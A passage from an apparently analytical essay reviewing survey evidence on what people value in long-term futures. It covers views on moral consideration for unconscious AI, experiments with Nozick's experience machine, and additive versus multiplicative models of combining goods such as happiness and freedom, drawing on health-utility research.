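Intelligence is the most relevant trait here because an unconscious civilization would have plenty of it. Dreksler and colleagues defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments, which doesn't obviously require feeling. Still, 84% of the public and 67% of the researchers said it contributes at least slightly to deserving moral consideration. This could mean that most people would give some moral weight to an intelligent but unconscious machine.

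Someone who thinks that intelligence matters only in a conscious being could truthfully say that it "contributes," yet give no consideration to a machine that had only intelligence. Participants may also have pictured a complete mind when rating each capacity. Free will without an inner life is hard to imagine, so the ratings for free will probably partly reflect the value people place on consciousness. To learn which capacities people consider essential, researchers would have to describe beings that have one capacity and explicitly lack the others.

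### What people mean by "consciousness"

Only a third of the public thought that subjective experience contributes a great deal, although many philosophers consider it the basis of all moral consideration. This may be partly because the phrase means little to most people. Dreksler and colleagues also asked some participants which capacities something needs in order to be conscious. Among the public, 88% chose self-awareness and 87% chose perception and awareness, but only 51% chose subjective experience, which philosophers usually treat as what consciousness is.

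A survey that asks about "a world without consciousness" without explaining the phrase could mislead its participants. Many would picture a world without self-awareness, which might still include contented cows. To avoid this, researchers would probably have to say that nothing in the world ever sees, hears, enjoys or suffers anything.

If a survey describes a world without consciousness, people might not believe the rest of the description. Dreksler and colleagues asked which tasks an AI would need subjective experience to perform as well as a skilled human. Most of the public thought AI could accumulate vast wealth (75%) and develop an important scientific theory (63%) without it. But 56% thought AI would need it to write a book that captures the complexity of the human condition, 61% to be a fair judge and 68% to be a therapist.

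Most people can therefore accept Bostrom's picture of economic and scientific progress without consciousness, but many would doubt that such a society could have great novels or fair courts. If researchers described an unconscious world with great literature, some participants would assume that the writers had feelings and so rate the world more highly, while others would assume that the books were bad. AI researchers would have less trouble with the description, because no more than half of them thought any one of the 13 tasks required subjective experience.

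### Nobody to wrong, and still something of worth

A survey about moral consideration, however well designed, could not settle Bostrom's claim that a society without consciousness has no value. Such a society contains nobody whom we could harm or benefit. To conclude that it has no value, we also have to assume that whatever is good must be good for someone. Moore rejected that assumption in 1903, and people can reject it without believing that mindless things have rights.

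A woman might think that only conscious beings can be wronged or benefited, and still think that some things have value without them. Suppose a space probe could leave one of two things on a planet that no conscious being will ever visit: a library of magnificent music and true scientific theories, or an equal mass of rubble. She would choose the library because she thinks the universe would be slightly better with it, though she doesn't think that she owes the library anything or that destroying it would wrong it. If Dreksler and colleagues had surveyed her, she could have said that an entity without feelings deserves no moral consideration, and we would have wrongly counted her as agreeing with Bostrom.

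It would also be a mistake to assume that people who think we can wrong something without consciousness must see much value in a world without consciousness. Someone might think we can wrong a tree by cutting it down for no reason, because we frustrate its striving to grow, and still think a universe containing only trees would be worth almost nothing compared with ours.

How *much* value people see therefore matters more than whether they see any. Suppose participants gave empty space 0 points, Moore's beautiful world 2 points and the same world with happy inhabitants 90. A researcher who had only asked them to choose between the beautiful world and empty space would report that everyone saw value in a world without consciousness. Yet by the participants' ratings, removing the inhabitants would destroy almost 98% of the value. This result would narrowly support Moore's original claim, but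 it would fit his later concession and the spirit of Bostrom's remark much better.

The inhabitants in this example are happy, but consciousness isn't always a gain, because conscious beings can also suffer. Dreksler and colleagues asked participants to imagine working for a company whose largest AI model might have subjective experience. Public support for the project was 42% when the researchers didn't mention safeguards against painful experiences, and 21% when they said there were none. Some participants may have distrusted a company that took no precautions, but the AI's possible suffering probably mattered to many of them. Someone who answers Tegmark's question by choosing an unconscious AI helper may likewise just want to be sure that it can't suffer. A person who thinks that most conscious lives contain more misery than happiness could prefer Moore's empty landscape to an inhabited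 one, even if they thought its beauty was worth nothing.

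## Which goods do people want in a future besides happiness?

One way to learn what people want besides happiness is to ask what they would refuse to give up for as much happiness as they like. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give you any experience you wanted. You might think you were writing a great novel or making a new friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes on your head. Nozick asked whether you should plug in for life, and he expected nearly everyone to say no.

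In 1989 Nozick revised his experience machine thought experiment to remove some incidental reasons for refusing to plug in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes this version, in which you forget that you plugged in, so knowing the truth can't spoil your pleasure. You can also build surprises into your programme. Friendly aliens offer machines to everybody, so nobody needs you to stay outside.

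Philosophers use the experience machine to test hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. If hedonism is right, a more pleasant life in the machine is a better life. Someone who refuses the machine presumably wants something besides pleasure, and Nozick thought they wanted contact with reality. For decades most philosophers found the argument decisive. Dan Weijers, a philosopher who has run many of the experiments on the machine, listed 28 scholars who thought the argument refuted hedonism.

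### Reasons for refusing

Most people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's original version to 79 first-year students, and 66 (84%) preferred reality. In PhilPapers' 2020 *Survey Results*, 77% of 1,642 philosophers said they would not enter the machine and 13% said they would. In PhilPapers' *Editors' thoughts*, the organizers wondered whether they should have asked if entering is rational. Some philosophers might have answered that question differently, because people can think entering is rational and still be unable to bring themselves to do it.

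The students gave many reasons for refusing, some of which had nothing to do with wanting to live in reality. About a third of those who refused rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Users of the 1974 machine come out at intervals to choose their next experiences, and another 9% said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing". A hedonist could give either reason. Others said they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had tried to rule out this reason.

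Weijers also set aside answers from people who found the machine "scary or unnatural", which he attributed to an overactive imagination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's main reasons for staying out. It would be unfair to dismiss people as biased for agreeing with him. But some of them may have been thinking of *The Matrix*, a film in which machines defeat humans in a war and keep them in a simulation. These people may have been refusing to be enslaved, in which case their answers are evidence about how they value freedom rather than contact with reality.

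People may also worry that entering the machine would amount to dying. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw pointed out that an ordinary person who suddenly seemed to rival Proust would find this odd. To make the experience convincing, the machine would have to erase much of what she knew about herself, and she might doubt that the contented novelist in the tank was still her.

### Already inside the machine

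If people refuse to plug in because they value reality, they should also want to leave the machine if they learn they are already in it. Adam Kolber proposed this reversal in 1994, and Felipe De Brigard later tested it on undergraduates who had not studied philosophy. In De Brigard's story, which The Chronicle of Higher Education retells, a man comes to your door and apologizes for a mistake. He says your life so far has been a computer program and offers to unplug you. The students read different descriptions of their life outside the machine.

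| What the students learned about their real life | Chose to return to it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| It is not at all like the life you have experienced | 41% |
| You are in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| You are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, attributed these answers to status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the current one. He thought the same bias would explain why many of his students chose to stay in their machines and why people refuse to enter Nozick's. He concluded that we shouldn't take the usual reaction to Nozick's machine as evidence that people value being in touch with reality. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, also thought that status quo bias best explained why people refuse. In his 2025 chapter *Reality Doesn't Matter*,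 De Brigard mentions risk aversion as another influence.

De Brigard's conclusion is stronger than his results justify. A preference for the status quo can explain why only 54% chose reality when they were already connected, compared with 84% in Weijers's test of the original story, but it can't explain why that 54% left. They gave up the only life they had known for one they knew nothing about, most likely because they wanted their lives to be real.

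The prison version is weak evidence of how much people value reality, because someone can value it a good deal and still not want to go to prison for it. Yet the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions only that version's 13% when it describes how far the preference for reality fell. The decline looks much smaller in the version without a prison.

The figures are also imprecise. Only about 24 students read each version, so a result of 54% is compatible with a true share anywhere from about a third to nearly three quarters. The first two rows of the table differ by about three students. De Brigard also didn't give any of his students Nozick's original story, so every comparison with it involves a different group of people.

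Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, raises another difficulty with reversing the story. People start in reality in Nozick's version and in the machine in De Brigard's, so a preference for the status quo could bias them towards reality in the first and towards the machine in the second. Neither version shows what people would choose without that bias.

The preference for the status quo may also not be a bias. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that people who leave the machine would lose particular things they care about, such as their relationships and familiar surroundings, and that it is rational to hold on to them. A mother who refuses to exchange her son for a better-behaved boy is also choosing the status quo, and few people would call that a mistake. When Smith put a similar question to a more varied group of people in two countries and emphasized that leaving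 would mean starting their lives over, 71% chose to stay in the machine.

### A choice for a stranger

Weijers tried to write a version in which neither option was the status quo. He asked students to choose for a stranger called Boris, who has just learned that he spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. Boris must now live permanently in one or the other, and he will not remember choosing. The students had to ignore the effects on his family and society and say what would be best for Boris himself.

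Of about 80 students, 54.5% chose the machine, compared with only 16% who would have entered Nozick's. In Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, a later talk, he divided the shift of about 40 percentage points into three steps:

- Removing irrelevant features of Nozick's story accounted for 16 points.
- Asking about a stranger instead of oneself accounted for 12.
- Giving the stranger a past divided between the machine and reality accounted for another 12.

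The third step is the only one that changes just the status quo. Choosing for a stranger might also reduce status quo bias, but then the choice no longer involves the chooser's own family, and someone else bears the risks. Status quo bias may therefore explain well under half of the shift.

Two versions of Weijers's Boris story happen to differ in how they describe freedom inside the machine. In the earlier one, Weijers told students that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, and just over 60% of 124 students chose the machine for Boris. In the later one, people in the machine only felt as if they made such decisions, and the share was about six percentage points lower. This could be because some people want real autonomy and not just the feeling of it, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size between two groups of students.

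*Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson 2018) describes how hedonists have used results like these to argue that most people have no intuition against their theory. But Boris's machine is far more enjoyable than his real life, so someone who chooses it for him may still think that reality is good for people but that the extra enjoyment matters more.

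Rowland tested this with 81 participants recruited online. He kept most of the story but changed Boris's past so that half of his best experiences had happened in the machine and half in reality, and he told participants that Boris would be equally happy in either. This time 73 participants (90%) chose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought that Boris would be safer or happier there.

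We can combine the two results. Let *R* be the value someone places on contact with reality, and *D* the extra happiness the machine offers. She chooses the machine if *D* is greater than *R*.

- In Rowland's version, *D* is zero, and 90% chose reality, so for them *R* was above zero.
- In Weijers's version, *D* is large, and about 45% chose reality, so for them *R* was greater than *D*.

If the two groups had similar attitudes, the difference of about 45 percentage points is made up of people who value reality, but less than the extra happiness on offer. Rowland thinks many people hold this kind of view. The calculation is rough because Weijers asked students and Rowland asked online workers. Boris's unhappy history in reality may also have made the machine look better to Weijers's students than it would have if his life had been average.

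Rowland's result has a weakness that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "freebie problem". When both lives are equally happy, people can choose reality without giving up any happiness. Even someone who thought there was only a 5% chance that reality matters would have reason to choose it. The 90% figure therefore doesn't measure how much people value reality.

The encyclopedia also objects that Rowland's participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. This objection is less serious, because Rowland asked them to explain their choices. Only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference, and most said that reality matters in itself. They might have invented these reasons to justify a forced choice, but if they had been indifferent, about half should have chosen the machine.

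### Happiness from a pill

A person in the experience machine loses contact with the world, and her feelings no longer fit her real circumstances. In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven separated these two losses by replacing the machine with a pill that changes a person's feelings but leaves her in contact with the world. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% of their participants would enter the machine and 53% would take the pill.

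Someone who takes the pill still sees the world as it is, and her friends and achievements are real, but she feels much better about everything. This helps explain why more people accept the pill than the machine, and it fits the idea that people refuse the machine partly to stay connected to reality. However, swallowing a pill is also more familiar than floating in a tank, so the higher acceptance may partly come from less fear of the technology.

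Taking the pill would not have cut people off from reality or their relationships, yet 47% did not accept it. They may have wanted their feelings to suit the situation. Few of us would envy a man who felt blissful at his daughter's funeral, for example. People may also have worried about addiction or side effects, which would have nothing to do with what they value.

### Do philosophers answer more consistently?

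Trained philosophers also seem to answer inconsistently. Guido Löhr compared them with lay people in 2018 using several versions of the experience machine, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosophers were only slightly more consistent.

Philosophers were no better than lay people at accepting the terms of the story. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the lay people gave explanations that ignored part of the story or added to it. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son," and another wrote that his girlfriend would be sad.

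These answers break the rules of the thought experiment, but they are useful evidence about what people want. If a philosopher can't ignore her husband and son even when told to, she probably cares about them more than about most things, and perhaps more than about whether her life is real.

Weijers gives a reason to use such stories anyway. When he asks people whether an event can make their lives worse if they never experience its effects, they answer confidently, but their answers often contradict what they say about a specific case, such as someone insulting them behind their backs. A survey that asked people directly whether they value contact with reality could have the same problem.

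### Friends and family

By 2018 Weijers himself suspected that much of the apparent status quo bias might be attachment to other people. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) presented two surveys of American online workers meant to test this.

In the first survey, participants imagined being offered a permanent place in a machine in the year 2062. Life there would be much more enjoyable than real life and free from illness and disability. Each machine would serve only one person, who would meet improved versions of their favourite people but no real people. Of 140 participants, 42% said that accepting would be the best thing to do for themselves. In the second survey, participants also read that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and that they would never have contact with them again. Of 101 participants, 68% accepted.

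Weijers concluded that people care less about reality than about their relationships. The 26-point rise suggests that many people who would stay in reality would do so to be with other people. Those who changed their answer apparently preferred simulated versions of their families to making real new friends.

The rise has other possible explanations. If everyone you know has left, your life can't stay as it was whether you plug in or not, so someone who only wanted things to stay the same would also have less reason to refuse. And when everyone you trust has accepted an offer, you may take this as a sign that the offer is good. Both effects would increase acceptance even among people who care little about their relationships.

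Even so, 32% refused. They chose a life without anyone they knew over a much more enjoyable one in which they would seem to have everyone back. Some may have distrusted the machine, but reality must have mattered a great deal to many of them.

Weijers found that people were more likely to accept the first offer if they were more interested in virtual reality or had felt depressed more often in the past week. The depression result makes sense if people weigh reality against happiness, because a person with little happiness has more to gain. People with supportive relationships were also more likely to accept, after accounting for their other answers about how well their lives were going. This was more surprising, because we would expect the opposite if people refused the machine to keep their friends. Weijers described the whole analysis as "fishing", because he had tested many characteristics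 without correcting for the chance that some would appear to matter by luck.

### When everyone is in the machine

All these experiments are about one person's life. In *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, Inglis (2021) instead asked about a whole future. She thought Nozick's machine and its successors didn't test hedonism fairly, because people inside them could still pursue things such as truth and beauty. In her scenario, every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces a constant high like that of heroin, with no virtual world.

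She asked participants at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should desire to achieve, and only 5.3% said yes, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This share is lower than the share who accepted the machine in any of the studies of individual lives, and it is good evidence that hardly anyone thinks pleasure alone is enough to make a future good.

We can't tell from Inglis's result which goods people want in a future besides happiness, because she removed reality, friendship, achievement, freedom and variety all at once, and any of these could be what her participants missed. The utopia in Schubert and colleagues' extinction experiments included every good that participants might want, so we can't tell from those experiments which ones mattered either.

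Inglis also combined the question of whether a world of pure pleasure would be good with the question of whether we should aim for it. A participant who thought such a world fairly good, and far better than an empty one, might still answer no because other futures within our reach would be much better, or because many people would have to be connected against their will. The 5.3% is therefore the share who would welcome this future, and the other participants may still have seen some value in it.

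The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests further reasons for caution. Participants may have imagined that a pleasure machine without a virtual world would be boring, although by definition it can't be, or they may have been disgusted by the thought of a planet of addicts. Imagining everyone connected to the machine may also make people think about right and wrong instead of how well the inhabitants' lives go.

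### From one life to a whole future

Some reasons for refusing Nozick's machine don't apply to a distant future. Suppose that in a thousand years everybody is born in a machine and lives there happily. Nobody has left a family behind, forgotten an earlier life or given up a familiar home. If people refuse the machine mainly for such reasons, they could still think that this future would be good.

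People in the future might also avoid the loneliness of Nozick's machine. Weijers's machines serve one person each, but a society could share a virtual world in which people fell in love with real people and raised real children. Someone who prefers reality only because her friends are there might be happy with such a world. To test this, researchers would have to ask people to rate a shared virtual world and an equally pleasant private one.

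Other objections become stronger if everyone enters the machine, because nobody is left to write novels or cure diseases. If only one man enters, other people will continue that work, and the world loses very little. Weijers and Rowland asked participants only what would be best for Boris and told them to ignore everyone else, so a participant could consistently recommend the machine to him and be horrified by a future in which everyone used it.

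The results from individual lives are therefore most useful for showing which goods people care about. Many people want contact with reality and real relationships, and will give up some happiness to have them. How much they would give up probably depends on whether they are choosing for themselves, for a stranger or for everyone. So we can't infer how many people would accept a future spent in machines from the 54.5% who preferred the machine for Boris or the 84% who refused Nozick's offer.

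## Does the lack of one good lower a future's value or destroy it?

People who want both happiness and freedom in a future can still disagree about how much a future with only one of them is worth. If the values of the two goods are added together, a world of contented slaves loses a large part of its value but keeps the rest, whereas if they are multiplied, it keeps hardly any. It is hard to find out which view people hold, because the most obvious questions would get the same answers either way.

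Suppose happiness and freedom can each score 0.9 or 0.1, where 0 means none and 1 means as much as possible. With equal weights, the additive model averages the two scores, and the multiplicative model multiplies them.

| Happiness | Freedom | Additive value | Multiplicative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

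Compared with a future that has plenty of both happiness and freedom, a happy future with little freedom has more than half the value under the additive model and one ninth under the multiplicative model.

### Why rankings can't settle it

Asking people to rank the four futures would not show which model fits their views better, because both models imply the same ranking. The future with plenty of both goods comes first, the one with little of either comes last, and the other two tie in the middle.

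A fifth future, with 0.5 for each good, looks more promising. The additive model gives it 0.5, the same as a happy future with little freedom, whereas the multiplicative model gives it 0.25, against 0.09. A participant who prefers the balanced future therefore seems to be multiplying. But she could also be adding up scores of her own that differ from the researchers' scores, because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum:

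log(happiness × freedom) = log(happiness) + log(freedom)

If all scores are above zero, ranking futures by the product of their scores gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the scores' logarithms. This is because the sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, and a larger number has a larger logarithm. Each good contributes separately to the sum, but gains count for more when its score is low. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much as going from 0.4 to 0.8. Many people may think about freedom in this way, since getting out of prison matters more than getting a slightly wider choice of holidays. They would prefer balanced futures without thinking that a lack of freedom makes happiness less valuable.

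Numerical ratings contain more information than rankings. On the additive model, losing freedom lowers a future's value by 0.4 whether or not people are happy, but on the multiplicative model it lowers the value by 0.72 in a happy world and only 0.08 in an unhappy one. Researchers could look for this pattern in people's ratings, but they would have to assume that a ten-point gap represents the same difference in value at the top of the scale as at the bottom. If participants use half the scale to separate bad futures that they value almost equally, their ratings could look additive even though they value futures multiplicatively.

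### A future with no freedom at all

Zero has no logarithm, so the multiplicative model can't be rewritten as an additive one when a good is missing completely. Suppose two futures have no freedom, and happiness is 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. Their additive values are 0.45 and 0.05, but their multiplicative values are both 0. Someone who multiplies should therefore be indifferent between them, because more happiness can't raise the value of a future without freedom.

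Taken literally, this view implies that it makes no difference whether billions of unfree people enjoy their lives, and probably few participants would accept that. But Yudkowsky's fragility claim is only that *nearly* all the value would disappear, so it allows a slight preference for the happier future. The freebie problem also arises here, because even someone who thinks happiness probably has no value without freedom would choose the happier future, just in case. Researchers therefore have to measure how strong the preference is.

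Researchers also have to make sure that participants understand what zero means. In one of their experiments on population ethics, Caviola and colleagues used a happiness scale from −100 to +100 and explained that someone at 0 feels neither good nor bad. They excluded 159 of their 622 recruits for getting this wrong, including 96 who thought that a person at 0 would be extremely unhappy. An error this common could decide the result of a test that depends on what happens at zero. Describing a world in which nobody ever makes a choice of their own would be safer than saying that freedom stands at 0.

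Even clear indifference would not prove that people multiply. Someone might judge a future by whichever good it has least of, and she would also find a future without freedom worthless. The result may also differ from one good to another. For example, a person might value futures like this:

value = happiness × (1 + freedom) / 2

A respondent could think that a future without happiness is worth nothing, but that removing all freedom from a perfectly free future only halves its value. Researchers would therefore have to test each good separately.

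### A coin toss between futures

It is also possible to test the models without removing any good completely. Participants choose between two coin tosses, each of which decides what the future will be like:

- **Matched toss:** if it lands heads, happiness and freedom are both at 0.9. If it lands tails, both are at 0.1.
- **Mixed toss:** if it lands heads, happiness is at 0.9 and freedom at 0.1. If it lands tails, it is the other way round.

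In both tosses, happiness has an even chance of being high, and so does freedom. Anyone who thinks each good adds value separately therefore has no reason to prefer either toss. The average values are as follows.

| Model | Matched toss | Mixed toss |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5 | (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5 |
| Multiplicative | (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41 | (0.09 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.09 |

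Someone who multiplies the amounts of the two goods should strongly prefer the matched toss, because only it can produce a future with plenty of both. Someone who adds the logarithms of the amounts should be indifferent, since log(0.81) + log(0.01) is exactly twice log(0.09). Choices between the tosses can therefore distinguish these two people, even though they would rank the futures identically.

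A cautious person may refuse the matched toss because it has a 50% chance of producing a world that is both miserable and unfree, even if she thinks that freedom is worth more to happy people. Choosing the matched toss is therefore better evidence of how people think goods combine than choosing the mixed one.

The coin toss shows whether the goods are complements, which means that each is worth more when the other is present. It doesn't show that either is worthless alone. Suppose someone values futures by this intermediate formula:

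value = ¼ happiness + ¼ freedom + ½ (happiness × freedom)

She prefers the matched toss (worth 0.455 to her) to the mixed one (worth 0.295). But she still values a happy future with no freedom at 0.225, so for her the lack of freedom greatly lowers the future's value without destroying it.

### Utopia needs survivors

The extinction experiments may suggest that survival and a good future are complements, meaning that they matter much more together than separately. Many more participants found extinction uniquely bad when Schubert and colleagues told them that humanity would enjoy a utopia if it survived.

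But the scenario itself ties them together. Humanity can't have a happy future if there are no humans, so survival multiplies everything else, however people combine happiness with freedom. Let survival be 1 if humanity continues and 0 if it goes extinct:

- additive: survival × (happiness + freedom) / 2
- multiplicative: survival × happiness × freedom

Suppose that participants who read nothing about the future imagine one that scores 0.5 on both goods, and those who read about the utopia imagine one that scores 0.9 on both. Reading about the utopia then raises the value lost in extinction from 0.5 to 0.9 on the additive model and from 0.25 to 0.81 on the multiplicative model. On both models, we should expect more people to find extinction uniquely bad after reading about the utopia, so the result can't be used to choose between them.

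The description also improved every good at once, presumably including freedom, which it never mentioned. To test whether happiness and freedom are complements, Schubert and colleagues would have needed two more groups, one reading about happy but unfree survivors and the other about free but unhappy ones.

Even with those groups, the researchers would have to be careful about inferring amounts of value from shares of participants. The number of answers that change would depend partly on how many people are close to the threshold for finding extinction uniquely bad, so a small reduction in the future's value could change many answers and a large one might change hardly any.

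### More people or happier people

Caviola and colleagues came closer to measuring how people combine two quantities, a civilization's size and its members' happiness. In one experiment, 789 Americans compared pairs of civilizations that would last for millions of years, one always ten times as large as the other. Some participants read that everyone in both civilizations would be happy, and others that everyone would be unhappy. All of them then compared civilizations whose members led exactly neutral lives. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 (strong preference for the smaller civilization) to 7 (strong preference for the larger one), with 4 meaning no preference.

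| Lives | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

People who judged civilizations by multiplying size by happiness would want happy civilizations to be larger and unhappy ones to be smaller, and wouldn't care how large neutral ones were. In the neutral row, participants had no overall preference about size across the three comparisons (4.04), but they preferred 10,000 people to 1,000 and 1 billion to 10 billion. So size seems to have mattered to them even when happiness was zero.

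Some of this may be a worry about crowding, which several participants mentioned even though the researchers had told them that there would be plenty of planets and no overpopulation. But crowding can't explain why the median participant thought that an unhappy civilization should ideally have 100 members. If a civilization's value were its population multiplied by its average happiness, the best number would be 0. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may value humanity's continued existence in itself, which would add to a future's value even if everyone in it were unhappy.

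Participants also gave people's happiness more weight than they would have by simply multiplying it by the number of people. They clearly preferred 4,000 people at a happiness level of 60 to 6,000 people at 40, although total happiness is 240,000 in both cases. Only 47% of participants realized that the totals were equal, but those who did all the sums correctly had the same preference.

In a further experiment, participants compared 1,000 people at the maximum happiness level of 100 with larger but less happy populations. On average, they preferred 100,000 people at level 90 to the smaller group, and were roughly indifferent when the larger group was at level 70. When the larger group was at level 50, they preferred the 1,000 very happy people, even when the alternative was a billion people with 500,000 times as much total happiness. The researchers suggest that people set a minimum for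 average happiness, below which no increase in numbers can compensate.

Such a minimum resembles the fragility claim, because a shortage of one thing cancels the benefit of having more of another. But it applied to people halfway between a neutral life and the best imaginable bliss, so no good was entirely missing from their lives. Participants prompted to reflect also had a weaker preference for the small population.

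These experiments have the same limitation as the extinction studies. Multiplying the number of people by their average happiness gives the same total as adding up everyone's happiness, just as 3 × 40 equals 40 + 40 + 40. Even a person who thinks in purely additive terms arrives at a product, so we can't tell from her answers whether she thinks happiness is worth less without freedom.

### What people say about health

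Health researchers have more experience measuring how people combine several goods. The Health Utilities Index scores patients' quality of life with a multiplicative formula fitted to the public's stated preferences. Its third version describes health by eight attributes: vision, hearing, speech, walking, dexterity, emotion, cognition and pain. *Multiattribute and single-attribute utility functions for the health utilities index mark 3* (2002) reports how a random sample of people in Hamilton, Ontario, valued different combinations.

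The researchers used the standard gamble. In its usual form, a person chooses between living in a certain state of health and taking a gamble that leads to either perfect health or death. If she is indifferent when the chance of perfect health is 70%, that state is worth 0.7 to her on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). Like the coin toss, this method can distinguish a sum from a product. Scores from the fitted formula agreed well with the scores people gave directly for 73 health states (a correlation of 0.88), but an additive formula might have done almost as well.

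In this field, "multiplicative" doesn't mean that the value is a pure product. *Identifying local barriers to access to healthcare services in Chile* gives the general formula. For two goods, each running from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, it reduces to:

value = *a* × happiness + *b* × freedom + (1 − *a* − *b*) × happiness × freedom

Here *a* is the value of a future with the best level of happiness and the worst level of freedom, and *b* is the value of a future with the worst level of happiness and the best level of freedom. If *a* and *b* add up to 1, the last term disappears and the formula is additive. If both are 0, the formula is a pure product. In the intermediate formula above, both are a quarter. The Chilean researchers chose the multiplicative form only because they had at least five attributes, so the use of such a formula is not in itself evidence about how people think.

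The fitted numbers are better evidence. *Development of the Incontinence Utility Index* reports them for five attributes of life with urinary problems, on a scale where perfect health is 0 and the worst state is 1. In one group of participants, the loss from having a single attribute at its worst level was between 0.28 and 0.56. The five losses add up to 2.08, more than twice the loss in the worst state, so a simple sum can't describe these people's preferences. The fitted formula gives a loss of 0.78 for the two most serious problems together, although their separate losses add up to 1.01.

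The multiplicative model predicts the same pattern for happiness and freedom. When both are plentiful, losing either one lowers the value by 0.72, and losing both lowers it by only 0.80, because the first loss already removes most of the value. But the health problems were much less destructive. The most serious single problem removed 56% of a life's value in one group and 78% in the other, leaving a substantial part.

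Similar patterns appear in many countries. Vasan Thakumar and Luo (2023), in *EQ-5D-5L Valuation Studies*, analysed 16 sets of valuations for a widely used questionnaire with five dimensions of health. They tested all ten pairs of dimensions for interactions, which occur when the amount one problem lowers the value of a person's health depends on whether the person also has another. The typical country had three significant interactions, whereas chance alone would produce about one for every two countries at the usual significance threshold. Two problems together usually reduced that value by less than the sum of their separate effects, and the most common interaction was between pain and anxiety or depression.

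*Does Inclusion of Interactions Result in Higher Precision of Estimated Health State Values?* found that a formula with interactions fitted 4,000 people's choices between pairs of health states only slightly better than an additive one. But such choices mainly show how people rank the states, and an additive formula can produce the same ranking as a multiplicative one. The small improvement in fit is therefore weak evidence that people value health states additively.

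If people value a future by multiplying scores for its goods, the lack of one good destroys the future's value only if that good's score can fall to zero or close to it. *Deriving utility scores for co-morbid conditions* describes a rule that multiplies the scores for a patient's separate illnesses, so a patient with two conditions that would each leave her at 0.9 gets 0.81. Similarly, someone might multiply happiness by freedom but think that a complete lack of freedom only reduces a future's value to 60% of what it would otherwise be.

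The lowest possible score on the Health Utilities Index is −0.36, which means that the public considered some states of health worse than death. A product of scores between 0 and 1 can never fall below 0, so it can't represent a future as worse than no future. Some people may see a world of unhappy slaves that way.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

Researchers could settle the question for happiness and freedom by giving the same participants both tests. They could describe civilizations on a distant planet, so that no participant's family or way of life was at stake. Happiness and freedom would each have three levels (none, little and plenty), making nine possible futures. Participants would value each future with a version of the standard gamble, comparing that future for certain with a gamble between the best of the nine and a lifeless planet. They could also say that they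 preferred the lifeless planet to that future. Finally, they would choose between the matched and mixed tosses or say that the two were equally good.

The table gives the values that four models predict if "none" is scored as 0, "little" as 0.1 and "plenty" as 0.9. In the scarcest-good model, a future's value equals its lower score.

| Future or toss | Additive | Multiplicative | Intermediate | Scarcest good |
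|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of both | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.855 | 0.9 |
| Plenty of happiness, little freedom | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.295 | 0.1 |
| Plenty of happiness, no freedom | 0.45 | 0 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Little happiness, no freedom | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Matched toss | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.455 | 0.5 |
| Mixed toss | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.295 | 0.1 |

If participants add the values of the two goods, they will be indifferent between the tosses and will value a happy, unfree future at about half as much as the best one. If they multiply, they will prefer the matched toss and won't care how happy unfree people are. If they hold the intermediate view, they will also prefer the matched toss but will care how happy unfree people are. The scarcest-good model differs from the multiplicative one mainly when both goods are low, where it gives a value of 0.1 instead of 0.01.

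The researchers would also have to ask participants how happy they believed the unfree people were. Suppose a participant who adds up the value of each good reads that these people are very happy, but imagines their happiness at 0.5 instead of 0.9 because she doubts that anyone could be happy without freedom. She then values a happy future with little freedom at 0.3 and the mixed toss at 0.4, so she prefers the matched toss. Her choice would look like evidence that the goods are complements, even though she made it only because she didn't believe the description.

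Researchers would also need to analyse each person's answers separately. If half the participants add and half multiply, their average answers will be exactly the same as those of a group in which everyone holds the intermediate view. Researchers who looked only at the averages would report that going from plenty of freedom to little removes about 65% of a happy future's value, even though half the participants thought it removed 44% and the other half 89%.

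## How far can these answers be trusted?

People who judge distant futures have to compare outcomes that nobody has experienced, some involving more lives than anyone can picture. Status quo bias and ambiguous words distort the answers to some questions. In almost any survey on the subject, respondents may also react weakly to large numbers, disbelieve the scenario, or differ from the public they are supposed to represent.

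### Large numbers of lives

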